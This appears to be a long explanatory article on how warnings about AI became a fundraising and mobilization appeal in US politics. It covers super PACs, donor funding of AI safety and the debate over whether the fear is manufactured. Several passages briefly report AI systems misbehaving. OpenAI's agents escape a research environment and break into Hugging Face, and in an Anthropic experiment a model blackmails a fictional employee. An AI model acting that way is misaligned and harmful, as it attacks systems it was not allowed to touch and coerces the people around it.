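# How fear of AI became a fundraising and mobilization appeal in politics

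## How campaigns and advocacy groups raise money, and when AI became one of their subjects

Politicians, campaign committees and advocacy groups in the United States use warnings about artificial intelligence to ask for money, votes and attention. The practice took shape between 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed public statements about the danger, and the November 2026 midterms, when rival political groups with money from the AI industry spent against each other. Similar campaigns run in Britain, though most of the evidence is American.

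One such appeal went out on 26 February 2026, five days before a Democratic primary in North Carolina. Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers, emailed supporters under the heading *Don't let an AI super PAC buy this election* (2026). "AI is spending big money to defeat her," the group wrote of its candidate, Nida Allam. It warned that an AI company's money would re-elect the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who would then go easy on the industry and on a new data center in the district. The group asked for $5, split between Allam and Justice Democrats, to keep a television ad on the air.

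The Justice Democrats email raised money against "AI" by pointing to the side of the industry's dispute that wants tighter rules. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) traced about $1.6 million of support for Foushee to Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network around the nonprofit Public First Action. The network wants more AI regulation and defends state AI laws against Congress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million. A network spokesman said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that the gift could pay only for public education on AI policy. A restricted gift can still free other money for campaign ads.

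A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and asks the audience to do something about it. When the warning is used to raise money, it is also monetized alarm, whether or not the danger is real. Many warnings about AI don't include a request for money. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on AI systems far more capable than people, begins its page *How You Can Help* with "We can prevent extinction if we act now" and asks readers to spend one to three minutes emailing, writing to or calling a lawmaker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, asks visitors to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others also pledge.

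Those requests are meant to mobilize people, which means getting them to act by giving, signing, marching or voting. Mobilizing people is different from changing what they think or raising an issue's salience, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues. For example, a voter can believe that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

The dangers also differ. Extinction risk, or existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Catastrophic risk is the wider possibility of mass harm from AI, including extinction. Present harms are those AI causes now or soon will: lost jobs, harm to children, bias, deepfakes, and data centers' demand for power and water. Justice Democrats appealed to the present harm from data centers and linked it to an older fear that the rich buy elections.

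### The legal forms of political money

Much of American campaign finance law depends on whether the candidate controls the money. A candidate committee runs the candidate's own campaign, and the law caps every gift to it. For 2025–2026, an individual may give up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the rules. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person may give a candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). Corporations may not give to candidates.

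A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so it buys its own ads. Super PACs grew out of two court rulings in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) describes the rulings as arguably the most fundamental changes to campaign finance law in decades. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court lifted the ban on independent corporate and union spending for or against candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a lower court then let groups that only spend independently accept contributions of any size.

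The tax code sets different political limits for two kinds of tax-exempt nonprofit. A charity, or 501(c)(3), may not "participate in, or intervene in" a campaign for or against any candidate, according to the law quoted in the IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention*. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024) explains that a social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and may also campaign, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. It can pay for political ads without naming its donors, but USAFacts' *Dark money definition* notes that it cannot give money to a candidate or a party.

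| Vehicle | What an individual may give | What a corporation may give | What it may do in an election | Does the public see the donors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate committee | $3,500 per election | Nothing | Run the campaign | Yes, above $200 |
| Conventional PAC | $5,000 a year | Nothing | Give to candidates, within limits | Yes, above $200 |
| Super PAC | Any amount | Any amount | Buy independent ads | Yes, but the donor may be a nonprofit |
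| Social welfare nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Any amount | Any amount | Campaign, if that is not its main work; fund super PACs | Usually not |
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Any amount | Any amount | Nothing for or against a candidate | Usually not |

The last two columns matter most when groups chain the forms together. A donor gives to a social welfare nonprofit, the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its source, so the original donor stays hidden. The Campaign Legal Center's *5 Ways Secret Money Makes Its Way into our Elections* calls this route a "daisy chain". Both sides of the AI fight have the structure for it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that a pro-regulation super PAC took in nearly $10 million from Public First Action in one reporting period. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and the public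 knows about Anthropic's $20 million contribution because Anthropic announced it. Massoglia's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025) reports that Leading the Future, the industry network on the other side, also combines super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits.

On 30 June 2026, during the election cycle, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect the ruling to make parties more attractive to donors while super PACs and 501(c)(4)s stay popular. The ruling left in place the caps on individual gifts and the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted in a client alert. Enforcement was limited for at least part of the period. Massoglia reported that in October 2025 the FEC had two of its six commissioners, too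 few for a quorum.

### Why large and small donors hear different appeals

Massoglia reports that in October 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave $3,300 each to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, the most the law then allowed. A year later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna committed $50 million to Leading the Future. Someone with millions to spend can give almost none of it directly to a candidate's campaign, but a super PAC or nonprofit can accept all of it. Because these groups need only a few such donors, the people who run them can approach each one in person with an argument about legislation.

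Those arguments contain warnings too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz co-funded Leading the Future. When the group started, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, wrote that the wrong policies could mean "ceding the future of AI" and, as a result, a weaker economy and a less secure country (Fortune, 2025). McCune described a danger and offered a political remedy, so his message fits the definition of a fear appeal as well as Allam's email does.

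A candidate committee has to raise money from thousands of people. It relies mainly on small-dollar donations, gifts of $200 or less that are usually made online in answer to an email or text. Campaigns do not have to publish these donors' names. MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026) collects subject lines from such appeals, including "Please read before deleting." In a June 2026 email, *Vitally important*, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told supporters that super PACs from AI, crypto and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC would spend many hundreds of millions of dollars in the midterms. He conceded that small donors could never match such sums, said that $40,000 could still make a real difference to a bare-bones campaign, and asked for $27 to split among three Senate candidates.

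Spending by large donors thus became a subject of appeals to small ones. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had helped write the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, was running for Congress when Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose him. Bores promptly asked for donations from people who "don't want Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy", as Newsio (2025) reported. Still, few fundraising emails were about AI. Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* analyzed about 280,000 candidate emails and found that 0.7 percent of Democratic fundraising emails in 2026 were substantively about AI, triple the share of a year earlier.

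Legal form also shapes what a group can ask for. The Sanders Institute, a charity, sent out *As we speak, the future of AI is being decided* in support of Sanders's bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. It asked readers to write to Congress and named no candidate to support. Sanders's political operation promoted the same plan in *AI was built on the collective knowledge of humanity* and asked for $27 at the end, partly to elect progressive candidates.

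In July 2026, MoveOn Civic Action, a progressive group whose donors get no tax deduction, sent an email titled *Will you sign the petition to demand Congress allow states to regulate AI?* The email was about AI until the request for money, where the subject changed to Donald Trump's "authoritarian takeover". MoveOn used the AI warning to collect signatures and an older, broader alarm to raise money. Because of cases like this, a count of AI emails is imperfect evidence that AI brings in money.

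Effective altruists are a group of donors between the small givers on mass mailing lists and billionaires. Their movement tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, and it is a main source of money for work on catastrophic risk from AI. Posts on its online forum, such as *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, argued for a candidate at length to readers who expect reasons and can often afford the legal maximum. Under another post, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, commenters discussed whether a publicly recorded gift might hurt the donor's chances of getting a later job in government, a concern that a supporter who gives $27 has little reason to share. One participant thought that most people hold back out of such caution and overrate their chances of ever getting the job.

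### How AI entered the fight, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- **May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, which leading researchers and company heads signed, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
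- **May to July 2025.** The House passed a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the provision out.
- **August 2025.** Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors and executives launched Leading the Future to support candidates who favor a single national framework over a patchwork of state laws.
- **Late 2025.** Brad Carson and allies set up Public First Action to back candidates who want stronger safeguards.
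- **November 2025.** Supporters of the block on state laws tried again, this time through the annual defense bill, and Senator Markey's office (2025) urged fellow Democrats to oppose it.
- **23 June 2026.** Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher, after both networks had spent heavily on the race.
- **3 November 2026.** Americans voted in the midterm elections.

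The warnings came about two years before the big political money. The 2023 signatories asked governments and laboratories to act, but asked nothing of the public. Protest groups later used the extinction statement to mobilize people, as when PauseAI US quoted it in an invitation to a *Nationwide Action Workshop* on how to contact Congress. The Senate vote and the arrival of Leading the Future then gave campaigners a named, well-funded opponent, which the 2023 statements had not. These events probably did more than the extinction statement to make AI a subject of donation emails, since the emails described here appeal to fear of rich men far more often than to fear of machines.

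### Three views of the practice

Some observers think donors, politicians and AI companies manufacture fear of AI for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner column *Bernie Sanders has launched a war against AI and robotics* accused the senator of voicing overwrought fears "designed more to enhance his personal power" than to solve a real problem. This is a hostile description of an issue entrepreneur, a politician or group that raises a neglected issue to gain support. Critics of AI companies similarly accuse executives of warning about their own products because a machine that might end the world sounds valuable.

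Others think the warnings are sincere and worth paying to spread. MIRI (2025) told potential donors in its year-end fundraiser that it would help third parties who are "raising the alarm about superintelligence". Someone who believes the danger is real would see asking for money to publicize it as an obvious duty, so the request is little evidence of motive.

A third position is that AI does damage, but that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. This disagreement affects which policies groups support. ControlAI says on its page about its US work that it does not support policies that fail to address extinction risk, such as data center moratoriums. Justice Democrats praised Allam for supporting such a moratorium.

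These positions differ on four questions that evidence can help answer. If fear does not make people give, fundraisers have much less reason to manufacture it, which weakens the charge that they do. Message tests, which show people different messages and compare their responses, can measure which AI warnings move people. They could show that extinction, on which safety groups have spent so much effort, persuades fewer people than lost jobs or harm to children. Records of who is paying can show whether the loudest alarm comes from people who profit by it, although those people may still be right. The complaint about present harms depends on crowding out, in which one risk loses attention or money because another gets more. That complaint would fail if people who start to worry about one danger from AI begin to worry about the rest.

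## The view that fear of AI is manufactured by donors and AI companies

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic that followed as people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or higher.

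The accusations came within days. On 14 September Bass (2026), a commentator on X, wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off" (regulatory capture is a company's use of regulation for its own ends). The next day Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported for Fox News on critics who saw a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism". The same day Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* for the left-leaning Byline Times, accused AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. On 17 September Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

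People who call the fear manufactured may mean that someone pays for it, that those who spread it don't believe it, or that the danger isn't real. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A cancer charity, for example, pays for warnings about smoking that it believes and that are true. A company could also warn of a real danger for purely selfish reasons.

### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

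The evidence that donors fund fear of AI comes mostly from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. On 17 October 2026 she estimated the funding for the field of "AI existential risk" at $2.879 billion, about 71 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary, Weiss-Blatt wrote of "a well-oiled machine behind this kind of AI panic". She had earlier told Fortune that the movement was not grassroots but "a top down one".

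Weiss-Blatt's total combines grants already made, transfers between organizations, sums that advisers recommended to donors, and commitments projected for 2026. A transfer can put the same money into the total twice, once when the first organization gives it and again when the second does. Donors may ignore recommendations. The projected commitments had not been spent when she published, so they could not yet have contributed to fear of AI. She also left out about $868 million, which would have taken the total past $3.7 billion.

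The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants in the field, shows how much the projections matter. These are its five largest funders, with money for AI safety only:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
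| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The funders in the bulletin total roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Some entries are rough. For example, Longview mainly advises other donors, and its 2026 figure is the growth in the money it had directed by June, doubled to cover the full year. The compiler also warns that some money appears in more than one row, though not enough to change the overall picture. A large part of Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion is therefore probably recent or still to come. Her earlier totals were far smaller. She explained in a post on X that estimates of $500 million and $883 million became $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion once she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute.

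She is right that the funding is concentrated. Coefficient accounts for about 72 percent of the bulletin's 2025 money, almost exactly the share she found. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest, most of the field would have to look for another funder.

Coefficient is not mainly an AI funder, however. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given away $7 billion so far and was on track for $2 billion in 2026, and called it a major force in global public health and animal welfare. In July it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty charities, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. That gift and the bulletin's $1 billion for AI would leave none of the $2 billion for animals or science, so the AI figure may be too high.

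The accusation depends more on what the AI money pays for than on its total. The grants described here pay for research, and little of the money reaches the public as a warning. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, received $36 million from Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $4.1 million for Epoch AI, which studies trends in the technology, and $775,000 for a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. FAR.AI, another research group, announced its funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

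Some grants pay for messaging. Weiss-Blatt found that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris appears in the documentary she reviewed. The grant's stated purpose was policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarized a Washington Post investigation that described safety groups working with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligent AI.

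The grants that are easy to find suggest that research gets much more money than publicity does, but they are a skewed sample because research groups like to announce their grants. The bulletin's compiler also did not know how much Coefficient had given to AI safety in unpublished grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient, has argued that most concrete progress came from people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years, not from splashy public communications". His examples include export controls on chips and the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act. This is a fair answer to the charge of propaganda, but it will not reassure people who worry that a few rich donors have quiet influence over policy.

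### Whether the money made Americans distrust AI

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, used Weiss-Blatt's research to explain public distrust of AI. In November 2025 he blamed this distrust on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg's Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He cited polls in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

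Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reply. Most people's fears, he said, "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". The public worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors Sacks named worry about extinction. If those donors' money had produced the public's fear, one would expect the public to share their fear of extinction.

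Adelstein's argument doesn't rule out that talk of extinction could have made people distrust AI in general, and that they then gave pollsters more ordinary reasons for their unease. But Sacks's comparison of China and the United States doesn't show that this happened. The two countries differ in their press, politics, recent economic growth and much else, any of which could explain the difference in polls. To show that the money caused the distrust, he would need to find that distrust rose when the spending rose, or that people who had seen the campaigns trusted AI less than similar people who had not.

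Fear of AI has also sometimes spread without donor money. Weiss-Blatt herself reported in December 2025 that Stop AI, a group that blockaded OpenAI's offices, had no donor funding, unlike much of the field. The group called itself "fucking poor" in a reply on X. Coxon's post reached more people than any paid campaign described here. Bass counts Coxon as part of Anthropic's network, but that explains at most why a researcher held such views, not why so many strangers wanted to read them.

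The other side's money has not won it trust. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, and by mid-October 2026 it faced an electorate that wanted AI regulated, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

In August 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause of the public's mood and called that mood "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and it is about as hard to test as the one Sacks gave, but it fits the ordinary worries that Adelstein listed.

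The funding has probably made the fear of extinction from AI more prominent, since without the money there would be fewer groups, reports and influencers warning about it. But the map of grants doesn't show whether Americans would trust AI more without the funding.

### "Regulatory capture based on fear-mongering"

A month earlier, on 14 October 2025, Sacks had made a more specific accusation. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In his account, Anthropic frightens officials into writing strict rules that cost so much to follow that only Anthropic can easily comply, and startups and open-source developers then drop out.

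Sacks was apparently thinking of California's Senate Bill 53, a law that requires AI developers to disclose more about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company would have preferred a single federal standard but backed the state bill because Congress had not acted. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups would benefit everyone.

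SB 53 would be an unlikely way to crush small competitors, because its heaviest duties fall on developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the end of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $9 billion a year, so the law covers it in full, along with Google, OpenAI and Meta. A startup with a few million dollars in sales is exempt from most of it. OpenAI, which had not supported the bill, said after it passed that it could "live with it".

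When Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, Amodei answered that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it had backed exempted companies with low revenue, companies that spend little on training, and less capable models. Kahn (2026) reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* and sided mostly with Amodei. Kahn argued that restaurants face more rules than AI developers do, and San Francisco still has over 3,000 of them. He granted that big chains find it easier to comply, but thought food safety rules left the public better off.

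The restaurant comparison only partly answers Sacks, because a city inspector does not have to approve every new dish. Sacks used the phrase "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and register cars, to describe an agency that would test models before release while developers waited in line. A company with billions in revenue can survive a delay that would ruin a smaller one. Thresholds also help only the companies that stay below them, and a startup that grows past the threshold takes on the full burden just as it begins to threaten the leading companies.

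Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot supervise it afterwards, while Anthropic sells access through computers that it or its partners control. A rule that held developers responsible for later misuse would therefore cost Anthropic much less than it would cost developers of open-weight models. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their risks. The effect on competition would depend on what those rules required.

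The charge therefore fails against SB 53, the law that seems to have provoked it, but could succeed against a licensing system. It doesn't require anyone to be lying in either case, because a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action may be an example.

On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker made a more personal accusation, based on hearsay. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might become "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not personally denied it.

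### Fear as advertising

Another version of the view predates the dispute over regulation and does not depend on donors. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. A critic who says that a product will control everyone's mind has accepted the seller's claim that it is immensely powerful. Vinsel was writing about critics, but others have since applied the idea to companies that make the frightening claims themselves. By this reasoning, a system that might end the world must be very capable, and so worth buying or investing in.

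*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares the executives to the tobacco industry. The group thinks it more likely that company heads saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead than that they agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting in 2023. The tobacco comparison is awkward in one respect, because tobacco companies denied for decades that their product killed people, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that theirs might.

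In July 2026 Anthropic aired a television ad that seemed to prove the critics right. The ad, made by the agency Mother to promote the company's assistant Claude, ran during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland (Hall, 2026, *Mother's new Anthropic ad*). *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes the ad, which opens on a burning house. A voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage of software scanning faces in a crowd. Another asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions".

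Anthropic defended the approach in its announcement, saying that people have "a lot of hard questions about AI" and that it was the company's job to address them. Sam Altman, who runs its main competitor, wrote that he had thought the ad was satire. Landymore wrote that the company was "putting on its most concerned face" to persuade viewers that it was the good one in the industry.

Landymore's reading fits the ad better than criti-hype does. The headstones remind viewers of a danger rather than advertising how clever Claude is, and the ad then presents Anthropic as a company that takes the danger seriously, much as an insurer's ad might show a flooded kitchen. The message is that someone is going to sell you this technology, so you should buy it from the careful people. This is still a commercial use of fear, and it makes Anthropic's warnings harder to take at face value, because the company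 gains if the public thinks AI is dangerous and its competitors are careless.

It is unclear whether the ad won any customers. In August 2026 Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and attributed the growth partly to strong demand for its coding tools. Companies that buy those tools can test whether they work. Baker, the investor who criticized Amodei on the podcast, made nearly the opposite of the complaint from Vinsel's followers. He thought Amodei's gloom was turning people against AI, feeding opposition to data centers and making business harder for the industry. Both complaints could be true if fear helps Anthropic against its competitors while hurting them all.

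A better case for the marketing theory came at the end of November, when a rumor spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption behind much of online banking. The same morning, Amodei called for more regulation of the most advanced AI, and Anthropic's stock jumped. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci built a New York Times essay around this sequence. Parekh (2026) recounts this in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic*, but leans against the view that the labs profit from panic. If investors bought because they believed the rumor, the same news both alarmed the public and raised the stock, as the criti-hype argument predicts.

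The rumor proved wrong that night. By then, people online had been urging each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. Parekh notes that Anthropic said nothing until the research paper came out in the evening. Its silence let the alarm continue for a day, but that does not show that the company started it.

### Whether the people who warn believe it

The charge of insincerity is the hardest to support with financial records. Weiss-Blatt's review quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says the people behind the "AI anxiety machine" know that they lack evidence and see "the believers" as "a market". He cites no document or witness to show what they privately know.

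The timing of Coefficient's interest in AI safety is evidence against his argument. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient became interested about ten years ago, when people found the subject weird. That was some five years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic stock cannot explain the original belief. Weiss-Blatt's own reporting on Stop AI also suggests that some of the fear is sincere. She quotes its co-founder Sam Kirchner, who faced trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, as saying "I'm willing to DIE for this".

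Bass has a stronger argument about what happened later. He says that the Good Ventures Foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna's charity, holds Anthropic stock whose value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He claims the same money supports METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which backs journalism about AI. In his words, "They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution". These figures come from an accuser, but the conflict of interest he describes does not depend on their being exact, and it could grow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in the next several years. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* noted that this expected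 giving depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

Berger rejects the label, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and points out that Coefficient shares many priorities with the OpenAI Foundation. Still, someone who sincerely believes a warning can be slow to notice evidence against it when their career, or their foundation's endowment, depends on the company at the center of it. This bias could also favor Anthropic by making evaluators gentler on the company whose stock pays them.

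The executives are more puzzling, since they build what they warn about. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, called it bizarre that an industry presents AI as essential and inevitable while also presenting it as a serious threat to everyone's life. He also noticed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) are common both among AI developers and among those warning about AI. This overlap could be a sign of coordination, but it is also what one would expect if a group of people came to believe early on that AI would be very powerful and then disagreed about whether to build it.

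### Whether the danger is real

Details about grants cannot show that a warning is false. Adelstein told Fortune that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Weiss-Blatt seems to know this, because when she disputes particular claims, she checks them instead of citing the money. The documentary presents an Anthropic experiment as if the model decided on its own to blackmail a fictional employee. She objects that the researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts to get that result. She also notes that the journalist Karen Hao had to correct a figure for data centers' water use in her book *Empire of AI* that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. That error concerned a present harm, not the extinction scenarios that Moskovitz's critics have in mind.

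Weiss-Blatt also rejects the popular claim that a sandwich shop faces more regulation than an AI company, which Kahn later used to defend Amodei. She points out that existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. Kahn admitted that the claim had become less true since California's law. They are partly discussing different kinds of regulation, since laws that apply to every business can punish harm after the fact but do not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

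The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this view. OpenAI's models escaped a controlled research environment and attacked the company, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Berger told Smith that what Coefficient's staff had predicted many years ago was now happening. He was defending his own grants, and one break-in is very far from human extinction. But OpenAI, which had the most to lose from the story, confirmed the break-in, so donors did not invent that danger.

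## The view that the warnings are sincere and worth paying to spread

Safety groups see the break-in at Hugging Face as an early sign of something much worse. If they are right, they could ask the public for money to spread that warning without having a hidden motive. Their case has several parts, and a reader can accept some without accepting others.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI repeated the passage to donors that December, including the sentence "We are not exaggerating for effect." MIRI's *Take Action* compares AI to a bridge: an engineer who is highly uncertain whether it will hold should not let traffic onto it. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, a small chance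 of killing everyone would justify a warning, as long as it is not negligible.

Safety groups add that hardly anyone has told the public about the risk. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a ControlAI appeal by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, describes more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never had anyone explain the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI) to them. The three blame experts who worry in private and say little in public. A US senator once asked Sam Altman whether he had been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By their account, Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment.

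This part of the case weakened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience. ControlAI would probably answer that one post is not enough, since Miotti and colleagues expect that people must encounter a message at least seven to ten times before they remember it.

The groups also say that the industry drowns them out. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. The post discloses that it comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and concedes that the comparison is uneven because ControlAI mostly approaches ordinary members of Parliament rather than ministers. In the United States the industry's advantage is less clear. Leading the Future is well funded, but AI safety philanthropists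 expected to give away far more in 2026, even if little of that pays for persuading voters.

Two organizers at PauseAI, a federation of protest groups that want a halt to advanced AI development, argue that private briefings alone won't get politicians to act. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who told them that she agreed with them but needed more public support first. In their view, a politician who believes a warning will still do nothing if no voter writes to her about it, so someone has to pay to organize voters.

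Fundraising is a duty on this view only if warning people helps, and some people doubt that even though they fear AI as much as ControlAI does. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, as ControlAI first titled its appeal on the forum LessWrong, drew a long reply from a reader who pointed out that early warnings about AI had led powerful people to build it themselves, founding OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader expected politicians to hear "superweapon" and race for it too. ControlAI's side answered that entrepreneurs start companies by habit, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which favors caution. Another commenter noted that politics had worked reasonably well to limit atomic weapons, and someone replied that it had also "worked very well for creating atomic weapons". Neither side had much evidence about how governments would react to this danger, which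 is probably the weakest part of the argument for fundraising.

### MIRI's fundraiser and its cinema campaign

MIRI spent about two decades on technical research into making advanced AI safe, then turned to warning about its dangers around 2022. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI told donors it expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. It said it would end the year with $10 million in reserve even if nobody gave, but wanted enough for two years. The appeal was calmer than campaign emails with subject lines like "Please read before deleting".

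MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million, and matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. The 195 new donors outnumbered the 155 returning ones, but the returning donors gave 62 percent of the money. The average gift was about $5,000, far above a small-dollar donation. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times the 350 donors' combined gifts, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

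MIRI warns the public, but its donations come from a few hundred people, many of whom already agreed with it, and a handful of very rich ones. MIRI says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it has brought in.

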